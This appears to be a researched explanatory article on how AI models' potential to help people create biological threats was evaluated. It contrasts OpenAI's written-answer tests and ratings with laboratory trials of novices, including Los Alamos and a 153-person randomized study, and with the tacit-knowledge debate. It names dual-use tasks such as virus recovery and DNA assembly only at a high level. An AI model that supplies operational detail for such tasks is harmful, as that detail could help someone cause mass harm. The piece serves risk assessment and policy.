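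The card for o3 and o4-mini came out the next day. OpenAI again found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and again rated them below high. But its summary no longer included the sentence about non-experts and laboratory skills. Instead, OpenAI warned that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. By then, a version of o3 that could browse the internet and did not refuse requests had scored above the median expert on open-ended ProtocolQA, one of the few tests on which every model had fallen short in December.

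The four biology tests OpenAI listed for o3 no longer included the expert comparison or the expert probing. OpenAI kept the long-form questions, still graded by o1-preview, but said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish between them.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as high risk for biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution, because it did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it rated o1-preview, OpenAI had treated the same lack of evidence as a reason for the lower rating of medium.

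## Do better-rated answers help people do laboratory work?

The biologists' preference for o1-preview soon became evidence in a wider debate. In January 2025, an international AI safety report for policymakers listed among its key findings that new language models could explain how to make pathogens and toxins, in instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD", and could also turn up details that specialists have trouble finding online. The report relied on OpenAI's tests of the o1 models but overstated what they had measured.

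| What the January 2025 report stated | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|
| Raters found o1's plans superior to those of PhD experts 72% of the time | Biologists judged o1-preview's written answer more accurate than an expert's in 72% of pairs |
| o1 gives details that expert evaluators could not find online | Two of six biologists said in a survey that the model was significantly helpful for such information |
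| People preferred o1's laboratory instructions 80% of the time | Biologists thought the model's procedure looked easier to carry out in 80% of pairs, without trying either one |
| A recent model had 100% and 80% success in simulated mass production and delivery | Apparently, the model's scores on written questions about those stages, which o1-preview graded |

"Plans" is the most misleading word here. A plan has to join all the stages together, whereas OpenAI's evaluators compared answers to individual questions.

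In the same key finding, the report also called the models' practical use to novices uncertain, and it later noted that OpenAI had not assessed it. At the time, nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work under a model's instruction. Details of the production and delivery tests were unavailable too, so readers could not tell how well those tests reflected the practical difficulties.

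A year later, the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), still listed how to estimate risk from demonstrated capabilities as the main gap in the evidence. Comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and researchers face legal and ethical limits. According to the report, it is unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

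### From a preferred answer to a successful experiment

To get from the biologists' preference to uplift, five things have to be true:

1. Evaluators prefer the model's text. OpenAI measured this directly.
2. The text is correct. Evaluators judged only which of two answers was more accurate.
3. The intended user can follow it. The evaluators who judged this had PhDs in biology.
4. The work succeeds. Nobody tried the procedures.
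5. The user could not have managed otherwise. OpenAI's comparison had no users, so it could not test this.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published in the same month as the full o1 card, argued that the whole field had a similar problem, because nobody had yet offered a detailed model or empirical analysis of how better access to information raises the risk of real-world harm. It also concluded that publicly available models did not meaningfully add to the risk already posed by the internet. With so few studies, that conclusion was about as uncertain as the opposite one.

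### Correct answers and usable protocols

The best evidence that models can write correct instructions comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute asked models for detailed protocols for biology procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses. Other language models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked at least one essential component. The institute also checked some protocols in a laboratory.

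This is a stricter test than picking the better of two answers. The institute first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1. It reported trends instead of results for named models, so its findings don't show whether o1-preview or o1 could produce such protocols.

The institute also tested whether a model could help non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used one had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. If 50% had succeeded, the model group's rate would be about 82%. Either would be a large effect, but the outcome measured was a written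 document.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar pattern on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either with models or without them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

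The models often scored higher on their own than novices using them did. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported average scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, of 22% for experts and 28% for novices with models. The latest models scored 55% to 61% alone, though they may be newer than the ones the novices used. Righetti had worried that a model's score might understate what a novice could do with its help, but in this study the score often overstated it, because the novices did not get the best available answers out of the models.

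### The Los Alamos study

When OpenAI (2024) announced its laboratory study with Los Alamos in July 2024, it acknowledged that written tasks "do not fully capture the skills required to actually conduct biological benchwork". It planned to test GPT-4o, including its vision and voice capabilities, with both experts and novices.

The published study is smaller and uses a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, started with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers then switched to typed questions and o1, which OpenAI had rated medium risk.

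Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 and one without it completed the procedure on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for only three of the four and two of the three, so the final difference between the groups was one person.

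Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues described the work as a pilot too small for statistically significant results. The published study included no experienced biologists, so it could not test OpenAI's claim that o1 helps experts.

Participants reported that o1's answers were often too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the work. OpenAI's evaluators may have favored the same detail, since they only had to read the answers.

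### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

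Participants received safety training, a description of each goal and access to an equipped laboratory, but no instruction in the techniques. They had to work out the rest themselves, including which materials to request from a list that contained irrelevant ones. All participants also had four hours of training in how to use language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

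The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, a difference far too small to show that either group did better.

Models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group than in the internet group.

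Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than their analysis of the main outcome, which they had committed to beforehand.

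The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect on completion, but it does not show that the models didn't help.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

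The UK institute's result and the trial can both be right, because they measured different things. Someone can write a feasible protocol and still choose the wrong materials, contaminate the cells or run out of time. Hong and colleagues saw something similar. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the internet group to request the correct ones.

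The models do seem to have helped less with laboratory work than with writing protocols. If they had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as they did for writing a protocol, about 25% of the model group, or 19 people, would have finished. Only four did, and the upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to a completion rate of only about 17%.

The UK institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. But it gave no success rate for people working without a model, and heavy users may have succeeded because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

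Neither result is specifically about o1-preview. The trial's participants used later models, including o3 and, towards the end, GPT-5, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If these models gave novices only modest help, o1-preview probably would not have given more, but the wide interval makes this a weak inference. The trial ended before any 2026 model came out, so its results don't put an upper limit on how much current models help.

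### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Many biologists would recognise OpenAI's argument that models cannot replace laboratory skills. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under their guidance. Even moving small amounts of liquid between containers takes practice. On this view, instructions have been available for decades, and a model that makes them easier to find or read removes a lesser obstacle than the lack of practical skill.

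Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that developing biological weapons depends on skills that are hard to put into words. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and to past efforts to write down how to construct pathogens. From these cases they listed "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a model can describe in text. They questioned three 2024 models and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

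One of the three was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low. In the final version, which RAND published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their dialogues support the narrower claim that models can produce accurate instructions, but don't show that a novice could carry them out. The explosives case shows that one untrained person managed difficult chemistry, but not how many others would fail or whether living cells tolerate mistakes as well.

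The trial's results offer some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard for people without a mentor. This fits the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which Jia, Bostock and Mak wrote for SecureBio in October 2026. They argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches things that text cannot.

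People failed because of the models' errors as well as their own poor technique. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice would find it hard to notice such errors.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reported how much this had mattered in the DNA assembly task. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, drew on the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Only 29 people made their final attempt with the right pieces of DNA and the right method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as requesting the correct pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the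 wrong ones. Counting all 56 gave a success rate of only 21%, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The higher figure may overstate the group's bench skills, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But choosing the pieces needed no manual skill, and a better model could have helped with it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so the researchers think future trials could show more uplift. Better advice would not have been enough for everyone, because 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method still failed.
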